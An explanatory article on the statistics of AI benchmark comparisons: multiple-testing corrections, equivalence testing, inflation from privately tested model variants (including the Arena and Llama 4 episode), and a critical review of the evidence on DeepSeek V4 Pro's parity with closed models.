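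The mix of questions within a benchmark also affects scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed that mix in several ways and found that a model's accuracy varied over a range of 3.4 points on average in English and 5 points in Korean. A developer who reports a favorable subset of a test can therefore gain a few points without omitting any benchmark.

### Separating luck from choice

If a model's lead on a benchmark is luck, it disappears on new questions of the same kind. If the lead survives, it is real, but the benchmark may have been chosen because it favors the model. Tests of other kinds show whether the lead is typical.

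Most published tables probably reflect both luck and real variation between tests. Suppose the true gaps vary as in the second example and each measured difference also has a standard error of 3 points. The open model then seems to tie or lead on about 4.6 tests, by an average of 3.9 points. Its true lead on those tests averages 2.1 points, and the other 1.8 points are due to luck. Rerunning the published tests with fresh questions would remove almost half the lead. The rest would remain and would still give the false impression that the open model leads on other tests too.

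### Correcting for many comparisons

A significance test starts from the assumption that two models are equally good. It calculates a *p*-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the measured one if that assumption is true. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when *p* is below 0.05. Two equal models will therefore differ "significantly" on 5% of tests, and on 20 independent tests the chance of at least one such false result is

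1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

This chance is called the familywise error rate. Its match with the 64% chance of three ties or wins is a coincidence. A false result is equally likely to favor either model, so the chance that the open model gets at least one false lead is about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is looser and is designed to keep the average share of false differences among those accepted at or below 5%. It compares the *p*-value at rank *i* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, finds the largest *p*-value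 within its limit, and accepts that difference and all those with smaller *p*-values.

With five tests, the three methods can give three different answers:

| Test | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.020, pass |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.030, pass |
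| D | 0.045 | 0.010, fail | 0.025, fail | 0.040, fail |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010, fail | 0.050, fail | 0.050, fail |

Without correction, four of the five differences would count as significant. Holm's method always yields at least as many significant results as Bonferroni's and needs no extra assumptions, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. Holm suits a headline that names the tests on which a model leads, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a long list of leads in which a few errors would do little harm.

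The choice between Holm and Bonferroni rarely matters much in practice. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) ran 2,496 tests in 16 groups. Of these tests, 1,798 were significant without correction, 1,400 with Holm and 1,347 with Bonferroni. The choice between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg can matter more. *ProactBench* (2026) examined 36 correlations between benchmarks, including six for a new measure it introduced. Three of those six were significant without correction and with Benjamini-Hochberg, but none was significant with Holm.

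Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change a ranking of open models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterward. In another reasonable analysis, one of those three narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.0033, with a *p*-value of 0.0034.

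All these methods need the number of tests the developer ran, including those it did not publish. Test A passes Bonferroni's limit if the developer ran only the five tests in the table. If it ran 20 and published five, the limit is 0.0025 and test A fails. An outsider who doesn't know the number can only guess, using the number of tests the developer and its rivals usually report.

Deciding which tests to group together also takes judgment. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of chatbots that give in to users, reports a result that failed Holm's test when the calculation included every comparison in the paper. The same result passed when the calculation included only the main comparisons, which the study argues is the fairer grouping. Researchers can usually justify the grouping that suits them, so they should choose the grouping before seeing the results.

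These corrections don't help when leads are real but unrepresentative. On a test with 5,000 shared questions, a 3.4-point lead is about six standard errors, assuming 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests is only about three. The four true leads in the second example would pass any of these corrections, and would pass more easily on larger tests. Correcting an unrepresentative table requires the missing results, or at least a list of the missing tests.

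### Correlated and duplicate tests

The 97% chance of at least one tie or win holds only if luck on each test is independent of luck on the others. Tests that share questions violate this assumption. If all 20 tests were copies of one test, the chance of at least one tie or win would be 16%, but if the open model tied or won on one, it would do so on all 20.

Between these extremes, correlation makes luck less likely to produce any wins but more likely to produce many. If the errors on every pair of tests correlate at 0.5, the chance of at least one tie or win falls from 97% to about 65%, while the chance of ties or wins on at least half the tests rises from 0.04% to about 10%. Many wins are therefore much weaker evidence when the tests overlap.

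Correlation also lowers the familywise error rate. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent comparisons. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections stay valid however the tests are correlated, but they can be too strict. If 20 tests were all copies of one test, the usual threshold of 0.05 would be correct, but Bonferroni would lower it to 0.0025.

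Copies also distort combined indices. Four copies shifted ranks by an average of 5.9 places. Lin and Lin reduced this to 1.9 by adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, and to 0.6 by also giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions.

The second adjustment can backfire when developers report different tests. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, models moved an average of 0.76 places with the similarity weights and 0.68 without them. The skill counted too little for models without scores on the copies, because only the original represented it and the original's weight had been reduced. Calculating each model's weights from the tests it reported cut the average movement to 0.15 places.

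A test with new questions on a subject the table already covers is more useful than a copy of an existing test. In a simulation, Lin and Lin found that copies left the error in a model's estimated ability unchanged, while new measurements of the same skill reduced it. But adding new tests of one skill can still make a table unrepresentative. Five independent coding tests measure coding well but little else, so the number of skills in a table matters as well as the number of tests.

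### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Significance tests limit false claims that one model is better, but not false claims that two models are equal, and corrections for multiple testing make false claims of equality easier. In the first example, the closed model's true 3-point lead is significant on an average of 3.4 of the 20 tests before correction and 0.4 after a Bonferroni correction. A developer could then correctly report that it found no significant difference on almost all of the tests, even though the open model is behind on every one.

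Small tests also produce apparent parity. Suppose an open model is truly 5 points behind, both models score around 80%, and their question-by-question results have a correlation of 0.5. On a test of 198 shared questions, the difference will fail to reach significance 58% of the time. With 50 questions, it will fail 86% of the time. Treating non-significant results as ties therefore favors developers who test on fewer questions.

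Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean that any difference is small or that the test was too weak to detect a large one. The industry-wide check for strategic reporting by Ho and colleagues found no significant effect, but could have missed one of several months. Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect is common in other fields too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

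### Testing for equality

An experiment can show that any difference between two models is too small to matter, though not that they are exactly equal. The researcher first sets an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. If the margin is 2 points, the researcher tests whether the data rule out that the open model is 2 or more points worse, and then whether they rule out that it is 2 or more points better. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the models are equivalent within 2 points. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests.

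An interval gives the same answer in four steps:

1. Set the margin before seeing any scores.
2. Run both models on the same questions and calculate the difference and its standard error.
3. Add and subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a 90% confidence interval. It is 90%, not 95%, because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end.
4. Call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

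Lakens distinguishes four outcomes, according to whether the data show a difference, equivalence, both or neither. With a 2-point margin, they could look like this:

| Open minus closed | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.8 | −1.6 to 1.0 | No | Yes |
| −4.0 | 0.8 | −5.3 to −2.7 | Yes | No |
| −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
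| −1.0 | 2.8 | −5.6 to 3.6 | No | No |

The third row describes an open model that is really behind, but by too little to matter. The fourth row, which has the standard error of a test like GPQA Diamond, is inconclusive. On such a test, even identical scores would give an interval of about ±4.7 points, so a single run cannot show equivalence within 2 points.

The number of questions needed follows from a formula in Lakens:

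*n* = 2(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β/2</sub>)² / Δ².

Here Δ is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the results on single questions. At 80% accuracy that standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so a 2-point margin gives Δ = 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. The two *z* values are 1.645 for tests at the 5% level and 1.282 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the models are equal. Each model then needs about 6,850 questions if the models answer separate sets. If they answer the same questions and their results correlate at 0.5, half as many are enough.

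| Margin | Questions per model, separate sets | Shared questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 27,400 | 13,700 |
| 2 points | 6,850 | 3,430 |
| 3 points | 3,050 | 1,520 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 550 |

These numbers assume that the models are exactly equal. If the open model is truly 1 point behind, showing that it is within 2 points takes about 9,900 shared questions instead of 3,430. Collecting several answers to each question reduces the number of questions needed, but only by averaging out the randomness in the answers.

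The margin has to be based on how the model will be used. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of difference would change a decision. For a buyer, that might be the number of extra failures that would cancel out the savings from a cheaper model. Lakens proposes that researchers with no such basis use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. That would be a poor rule for parity claims because it gives the smallest tests the widest margins. Under that rule, a developer with 198 shared questions could claim a margin of about 8 points.

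The unit of the margin also matters, especially near the top of the scale. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) compared how well medical AI models perform for different groups of patients, counting ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as equal. Showing equivalence took about 1,200 patients for the share of cases a model caught (75%) and about 11,100 for the share it missed (25%). Similarly, a model that scores 96% has about 98% of the accuracy of a model that scores 98%, but makes twice as many errors. A claim of equality should state whether the margin applies to the difference in points, the ratio of accuracies or the ratio of errors.

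Most parity claims need only one of the two tests, because they would still hold if the open model were better. Medical researchers call a trial that uses only this test a non-inferiority trial.

If a developer can pick whichever tests show equivalence, false findings of equivalence accumulate as false positives do in ordinary significance testing, and the same corrections apply. No correction is needed if the models must be equivalent on every test, but equal models will then often fail when there are many tests. With 80% power on each of 20 independent tests, two equal models would pass all of them only about 1% of the time.

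A margin for the average difference is usually more practical. The 20 tests in the first example contain 7,100 questions per model, and the average difference has a standard error of 0.67 points. With a 2-point margin, two equal models would have about an 82% chance of passing, while the open model in the example, which is 3 points behind, would almost never pass. The result applies only to the tests in the average, so a model could pass on a favorable set while trailing on most other tests.

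## Allowing for model variants that were tested in private

Readers can often find out which tests a developer left out of a results table, but rarely which versions of the model. Developers commonly finish training with several slightly different candidates, score them all and release one. If they release the one with the highest score, part of that score is probably luck. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires a count of everything the developer tried, which outsiders seldom have.

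### How the best score rises with the number of versions

Suppose a developer scores *k* equally good versions of a model on one test and publishes only the highest result. On average, the published score will be too high by

SE × *m*<sub>*k*</sub> × √(1 − *ρ*).

Here SE is the standard error of one score, *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average highest value among *k* independent draws from a standard bell curve, and *ρ* is the correlation between the versions' chance errors. For a model that scores about 80% on GPQA Diamond, where the standard error is 2.8 points, the formula gives:

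| Versions tried | *m*<sub>*k*</sub> | Excess if *ρ* = 0 | Excess if *ρ* = 0.56 | Excess if *ρ* = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 points | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Closely related versions raise the best score less because they tend to get the same questions right. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together, so only luck they don't share can put one ahead. Copies that always gave identical answers wouldn't raise the best score. Each added version also raises it by less than the one before. When errors are independent, going from one version to ten adds 4.3 points, but going from ten to fifty adds only 2.

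If some versions really are better than others, part of the top scorer's lead over the average version reflects that difference. When the true differences are as large as the chance errors, and the two are independent and normally distributed, about half of the lead is real and the rest is luck.

### Private testing before Llama 4

The best-known case comes from Arena, the voting website whose ratings Stanford HAI used. Its operator, LMArena, previously called it Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected 5,800 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 models to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google.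 Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images.

Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so these counts are approximate. The three months also happened to include Meta's launch, and other developers may have tested as many versions before their own launches.

Because Llama 4 is an open-weight model, this private testing could make an open model look better. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that tested 27 versions privately then published one that ranked second. Arena later explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was an experimental version customized for human preference. It then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. Anyone who cited the first entry's rank as proof that open models had caught up was citing a different model from the one people could download.

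Singh and colleagues estimated the effect of private testing with a simulation and by submitting their own models. In the simulation, publishing the best of 20 versions raised the expected rating by about 50 points, although the paper's summary of findings gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. Two identical copies of one submitted model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

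Based on the published margins of error, the gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary luck. The gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and argued that this gain fades as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the original simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that it mixed luck with real differences between versions. The current version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates individual votes instead.

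The two estimates are easier to reconcile than they appear. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would then be rated about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. For a developer to gain 50 points from 20 versions, the versions' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would not produce that much variation with 3,000 votes per version, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

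LMArena considers it harmless for developers to test variants in private and pick the best one, since a good benchmark should help them find their best model. This is a fair defense if the public gets the version that won and readers take the rating only as a measure of what Arena's voters like. But a version chosen for its Arena rating may not have the same advantage on other work. The difference in rating is also modest. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, and a 50-point lead about 57%.

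Some estimates of the effect of luck alone are larger. Yang and Chen cite Messing's calculation of 56 points for 27 versions, which also counts variation from prompts, model settings and the choice of judge. Better test design would reduce this to 32 points.

### Advantages for closed models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports other advantages for closed models. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Meta, which releases open-weight models, reached 17.9%, so openness was not the only factor. Over the whole period, closed models received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 models that Singh and colleagues classed as fully open source received 8.9%. The two open groups together received 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's own figure of 40.9% for all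 open models.

Appearing more often makes a model's rating more precise, not higher. The advantage is the data, since a developer that serves its own model sees every question users send to it. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times with different shares of Arena data. They compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of its training data. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over to that test. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's rating from human voters would rise.

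Arena also removed open models more often. By the time of the study, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of closed models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open models. A removed model keeps a rating based on the prompts people sent before it left, and the mix of prompts changes over time. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. In a simulation with a similar shift, removing one of four models halfway through changed the order of the other three. Removal therefore makes old ratings less reliable, but it could raise or lower any particular model's rating.

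The combined effect on the gap between open and closed models is unknown. Private testing helped closed models too, since all but one of Google's ten private versions seem to have belonged to its closed Gemini family. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose open-weight models were on the leaderboard. LMArena also had an interest in defending its site.

### What has changed since 2025

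LMArena promised clearer rules, and it has introduced several. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it explicitly allowed every developer to test several private versions and promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has labeled the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before the official release to confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model. The April version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still mentioned showing new and leading models more often, but the current version does not.

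How much the new votes help depends on whether Arena still counts the old ones. If it pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of the luck remains, or roughly 7 of LMArena's 11 points. Counting only the new votes would remove all of it. Arena has recalculated ratings from later votes at least once, in July 2026, when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to count only votes since 1 July. The changelog doesn't give a reason.

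Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. The current policy requires neither. Developers still receive private test results in confidence and may withdraw a model before testing ends. Willison objected in 2025 that hiding the losing scores encourages gaming and deprives the public of useful information, and that objection still applies.

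### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

If every candidate's score is public, statisticians can correct for choosing the best. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues do this for the models on a leaderboard in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They repeatedly resample the test's tasks, which shows how inflated the scores of high-ranked models tend to be. Their method assumes a fixed pool of models, so it can't correct for versions that only their developer has seen.

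Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden versions there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. Their method has five steps:

1. Take one model's published lead over a named rival and divide it by its standard error. Call the result *z*.
2. Assume that none of the developer's *k* versions is truly better than the rival. This is the null hypothesis. The hardest case to rule out is that all *k* are exactly as good as the rival, because weaker versions would be less likely to produce a large lead.
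3. Calculate the chance that the luckiest of these *k* versions would lead by at least *z*.
4. Increase *k* until that chance exceeds 5%. The last value that passes is the largest number of versions the lead can survive.
5. Repeat the calculation for different correlations between the versions, and plot the results as a curve.

The chance in step 3 is the average, over all values of *H*, of

1 − Φ((*z* − √*r* *H*) / √(1 − *r*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

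*H* is the luck that all the versions share, and it follows a standard bell curve. Φ gives the probability that a draw from such a curve falls below a given value, and *r* is the correlation between the versions' leads. Once *H* is fixed, the remaining luck is independent, so raising Φ to the power *k* gives the chance that every version stays below *z*. The leads are correlated even if the scores are not, because each lead subtracts the same rival's score. If *ρ*<sub>*b*</sub> is the correlation between a version's score and the rival's,

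*r* = 1 − (1 − *ρ*) / (2(1 − *ρ*<sub>*b*</sub>)).

For example, if the curve has a height of 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead is convincing for up to 17 versions, as long as every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.56. The condition uses the lowest correlation rather than the average because one unusual version among many near-copies adds another real chance of a lucky score.

Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 versions as their reference case. When the correlation with the rival is 0.5, the lead has to reach these levels:

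| Correlation between the 27 versions | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| Unknown (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

With only one version, the lead would need to be 1.64 standard errors, the usual threshold for a one-sided test. At a correlation of 0.86, the 27 versions' random errors are so similar that the threshold is the same as for about five independent versions. At a correlation of 0.42, it is the same as for about 19.

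### Choosing the correlation

The right correlation is hard to choose even with full access to a family of models. Yang and Chen gave a small test and a large test to five versions of one small model. Pooling the questions from both tests gave a typical correlation of 0.90, because most of the questions came from the large test, on which the versions behaved almost identically. But when a leaderboard averages the two tests, most of the chance error comes from the small test, and the correlation between the average scores was only 0.46.

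Even that figure depends on what counts as a new sample. Resampling whole subjects from the larger test, instead of single questions, raised the correlation to 0.92. The 27 versions in this family could therefore be equivalent to fewer than 5 independent ones or more than 14.

Similarity between versions of a model does little to limit the advantage of picking the best one on Arena, because each version gets its own voters and questions. In an older set of Arena votes, Yang and Chen estimated near-zero correlations, from −0.05 to −0.02, for five pairs of models from the same developers. The separate voters and questions also explain how two identical copies could receive ratings 17 points apart. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten in this data, but its lead over the next model was about one standard error, too small to be convincing even if no hidden versions had been tested.

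### An audit of published leads

Yang and Chen drew their 394 neighboring pairs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that has since closed. The two models in each pair had different developers. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to rule out chance, even assuming that the developer had tried only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of the leads were below 0.78. Neighbors on such a crowded list are bound to have close scores, so this result doesn't mean that models far apart in the ranking are equally good.

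Hidden versions matter only for the few leads that pass this first check. The three from the original leaderboard and one from its second edition had different outcomes:

| Lead | Standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original leaderboard, third place | 1.81 | Fails with three or more versions |
| Original leaderboard, first place | 2.61 | At a correlation of 0.56, passes with 5 versions and fails with 20 |
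| Original leaderboard, second place | 3.26 | Too similar to its rival for the curve, but passes Bonferroni's correction for 27 versions |
| Second edition, fourth place | 3.01 | Passes every adjustment shown for 27 versions |

The adjustments allow for the standard error and the correlation with the rival being estimates, which choosing the best version may have affected. With all the adjustments, the first-place lead survives an allowance for 27 versions only if the correlation is at least 0.85, compared with 0.69 without them.

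None of these results shows how many versions a developer tried, or even whether it tried more than one. Public records don't show this either. About 68% of the organizations on the leaderboard submitted at least two models and 3.2% submitted at least 27, but those figures count public entries, not the versions tried for each entry. A lead that fails the test may still be real.

The method's most restrictive assumption is that the developer fixed its set of candidates before seeing any scores, though it may then choose among them however it likes. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer uses benchmark results to decide how to train the next version. Many developers probably do this, and the audit had no private records that could show which ones did. The correlations come from public models and small experiments, so they could be different within a leading company's model family.

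### Applying the method to a parity claim

Yang and Chen test whether one model is ahead of another, but their thresholds also apply to testing whether an open model is close enough to count as equal. The reader adds the equivalence margin to the open model's lead before dividing by the standard error. If the margin is 2 points, the two models have identical scores, and the difference has a standard error of 0.8 points, then *z* is 2/0.8, or 2.5, well above the 1.64 needed for a single version. If the open model was the best of 27 versions and the correlation with the rival is 0.5, the claim passes when the versions correlate with each other at 0.86 and fails at 0.56.

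This test treats the rival's score as fixed, which is too strict if the closed developer also published its best result. On Arena, with 3,000 votes for each version, the highest-rated of 27 equally good open versions would have a rating about 13 points too high. If the closed rival was the highest-rated of 10, its rating would be about 10 points too high, and the gap would be off by about 3 points. Correcting a comparison therefore requires knowing how many versions each developer tried.

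## Judging two claims: DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published results that put DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro near the best closed models, and outsiders tested both models soon afterward. Much of the outside evidence weakened DeepSeek's claim and supported Moonshot AI's. But outside testers also choose benchmarks, settings and competing models, so their results need the same checks as the developers'.

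### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more modest than the debate about it suggests. It puts the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, because V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also rates the model slightly below the best closed models on agent tasks. Elsewhere it claims more boldly that V4 Pro matches the best closed models on many reasoning measures, and that an open model has equaled a closed one at competitive programming for the first time.

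CAISI wrote that, by DeepSeek's scores, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores, but DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, at least for reasoning.

CAISI's reading of the scores is fair. DeepSeek's main table has 22 tests, and V4 Pro at its highest effort setting compares with the three closed rivals as follows:

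| Closed rival | Tests with both scores | V4 Pro leads | Ties | V4 Pro trails | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 13 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 11 | 1 | 9 | −1.4 |

The averages leave out two tests that use ratings instead of percentages. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 on most tests but is ahead on average, mainly because of large leads on olympiad mathematics questions (14.5 points) and a test of factual recall (11.7 points). DeepSeek published its losses as well as its wins, but its table leaves out GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month.

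### DeepSeek's settings

For coding tests, DeepSeek ran its own models in a simple scaffold it had built, with a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps. The report doesn't describe a matching setup for the closed models' coding scores. For the two tests with very long documents, DeepSeek reran Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself so that the configurations would match. It left GPT-5.4 out of those tests because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the requests. Some scores for two open rivals, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, are also missing because their services were too busy.

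At its highest effort setting, V4 Pro also got a special prompt for mathematics that asked for a rigorous proof along with the answer, which could raise its scores a little. DeepSeek made another choice that lowered the model's reported score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It published 67.9% on the original test, which is known to have faulty tasks, although the model scored about 72% on a verified subset.

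The report's internal tests are much weaker evidence. DeepSeek collected about 200 coding tasks from its engineers and kept 30. V4 Pro solved 67% of those 30 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%, a difference of one task. Judges who didn't know which model had written which answer also compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks in Chinese. They rated V4 Pro's work as good or better 63% of the time. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Just over half said yes, but they were judging their employer's product.

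### CAISI's nine tests

CAISI tested five kinds of skill. Its table gives these scores, in percent:

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro minus Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
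| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | +2 |

CAISI developed CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, and PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. OpenAI's FrontierScience contains both olympiad problems and research-level questions.

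V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests. Whether it is behind overall, and by how much, depends on how a reader averages them:

| Tests included | V4 Pro minus Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro minus GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally weighted | −4.8 | −14.4 |
| All nine, with the five domains equally weighted | −7.7 | −20.0 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

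Three tests therefore account for the whole deficit against Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's table includes none of them, but that alone isn't a sign of selective reporting. PortBench isn't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have run it. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the three from outside CAISI, and the only one whose absence might count against DeepSeek.

Two tests appear in both DeepSeek's and CAISI's tables, so we can separate the effect of the settings from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, the two sources agree almost exactly, with V4 Pro about one point behind Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's table and 74% in CAISI's, while Opus scored 80.8% and 79%. CAISI ran both models in the same standard scaffold with the same token budget, so V4 Pro had neither DeepSeek's own scaffold nor the 500 steps. The change of setup widened the gap from 0.2 points to five, although chance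 may explain some of that.

### How CAISI turned scores into months

CAISI uses the same school-examination method as Epoch AI, but applies it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope that Epoch AI gives each benchmark, so a model's chance of solving a question depends only on its capability minus the question's difficulty. CAISI converts the capabilities to a scale on which each 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

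CAISI estimated the lag by plotting the capabilities of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates and drawing a trend line through each group. The American line is roughly eight months ahead. This is a gap between countries, and CAISI gives no margin of error for it. The capability scores do have margins (±28 points for V4 Pro), but these don't account for how the results might differ with another set of tests.

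The size of the gap depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives each domain a fifth of the total weight and divides that share equally among the domain's tests. In the nine-test table, the hacking and abstract-reasoning tests would each carry 20% because each is alone in its domain, and PortBench would carry 10%. The three tests on which V4 Pro does worst would therefore make up half of the result, compared with a third in a simple average. Weighting domains equally is reasonable, but so is weighting tests equally, which would show a smaller gap.

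A single capability number also describes V4 Pro poorly. This method puts V4 Pro 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which implies that Opus 4.6 should be more likely to solve every task. Yet V4 Pro beat it on all three mathematics tests. The "eight months behind" figure averages skills in which V4 Pro is level or ahead with others in which it is far behind.

### Checking CAISI's evaluation

CAISI writes that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and so did not choose tests for their results. It gives no date for this decision and links to no plan. For five of the nine tests, it refers readers to its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, so it had evidently settled on those before V4 Pro existed. V4 Pro averages 0.4 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on these five tests, but 11 points behind on the other four, which CAISI describes for the first time alongside the V4 Pro results. CAISI may well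 have chosen all four before it saw any scores. A dated document would prove this, which matters because these four tests produce the entire gap.

The lag estimate is harder to reconstruct than the table. CAISI's capability graph draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, but the page lists only nine benchmarks. The table also omits GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro supposedly equals.

CAISI's own presentation is selective in one figure, which has two panels. One shows tests that DeepSeek chose and reported, on which V4 Pro looks roughly level with American models. The other shows tests from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models," according to the caption, so CAISI picked these tests by their results. Seven of CAISI's nine tests are missing from DeepSeek's main table, and V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of those seven. Someone who saw only the figure would think V4 Pro did badly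 on whatever DeepSeek hadn't reported.

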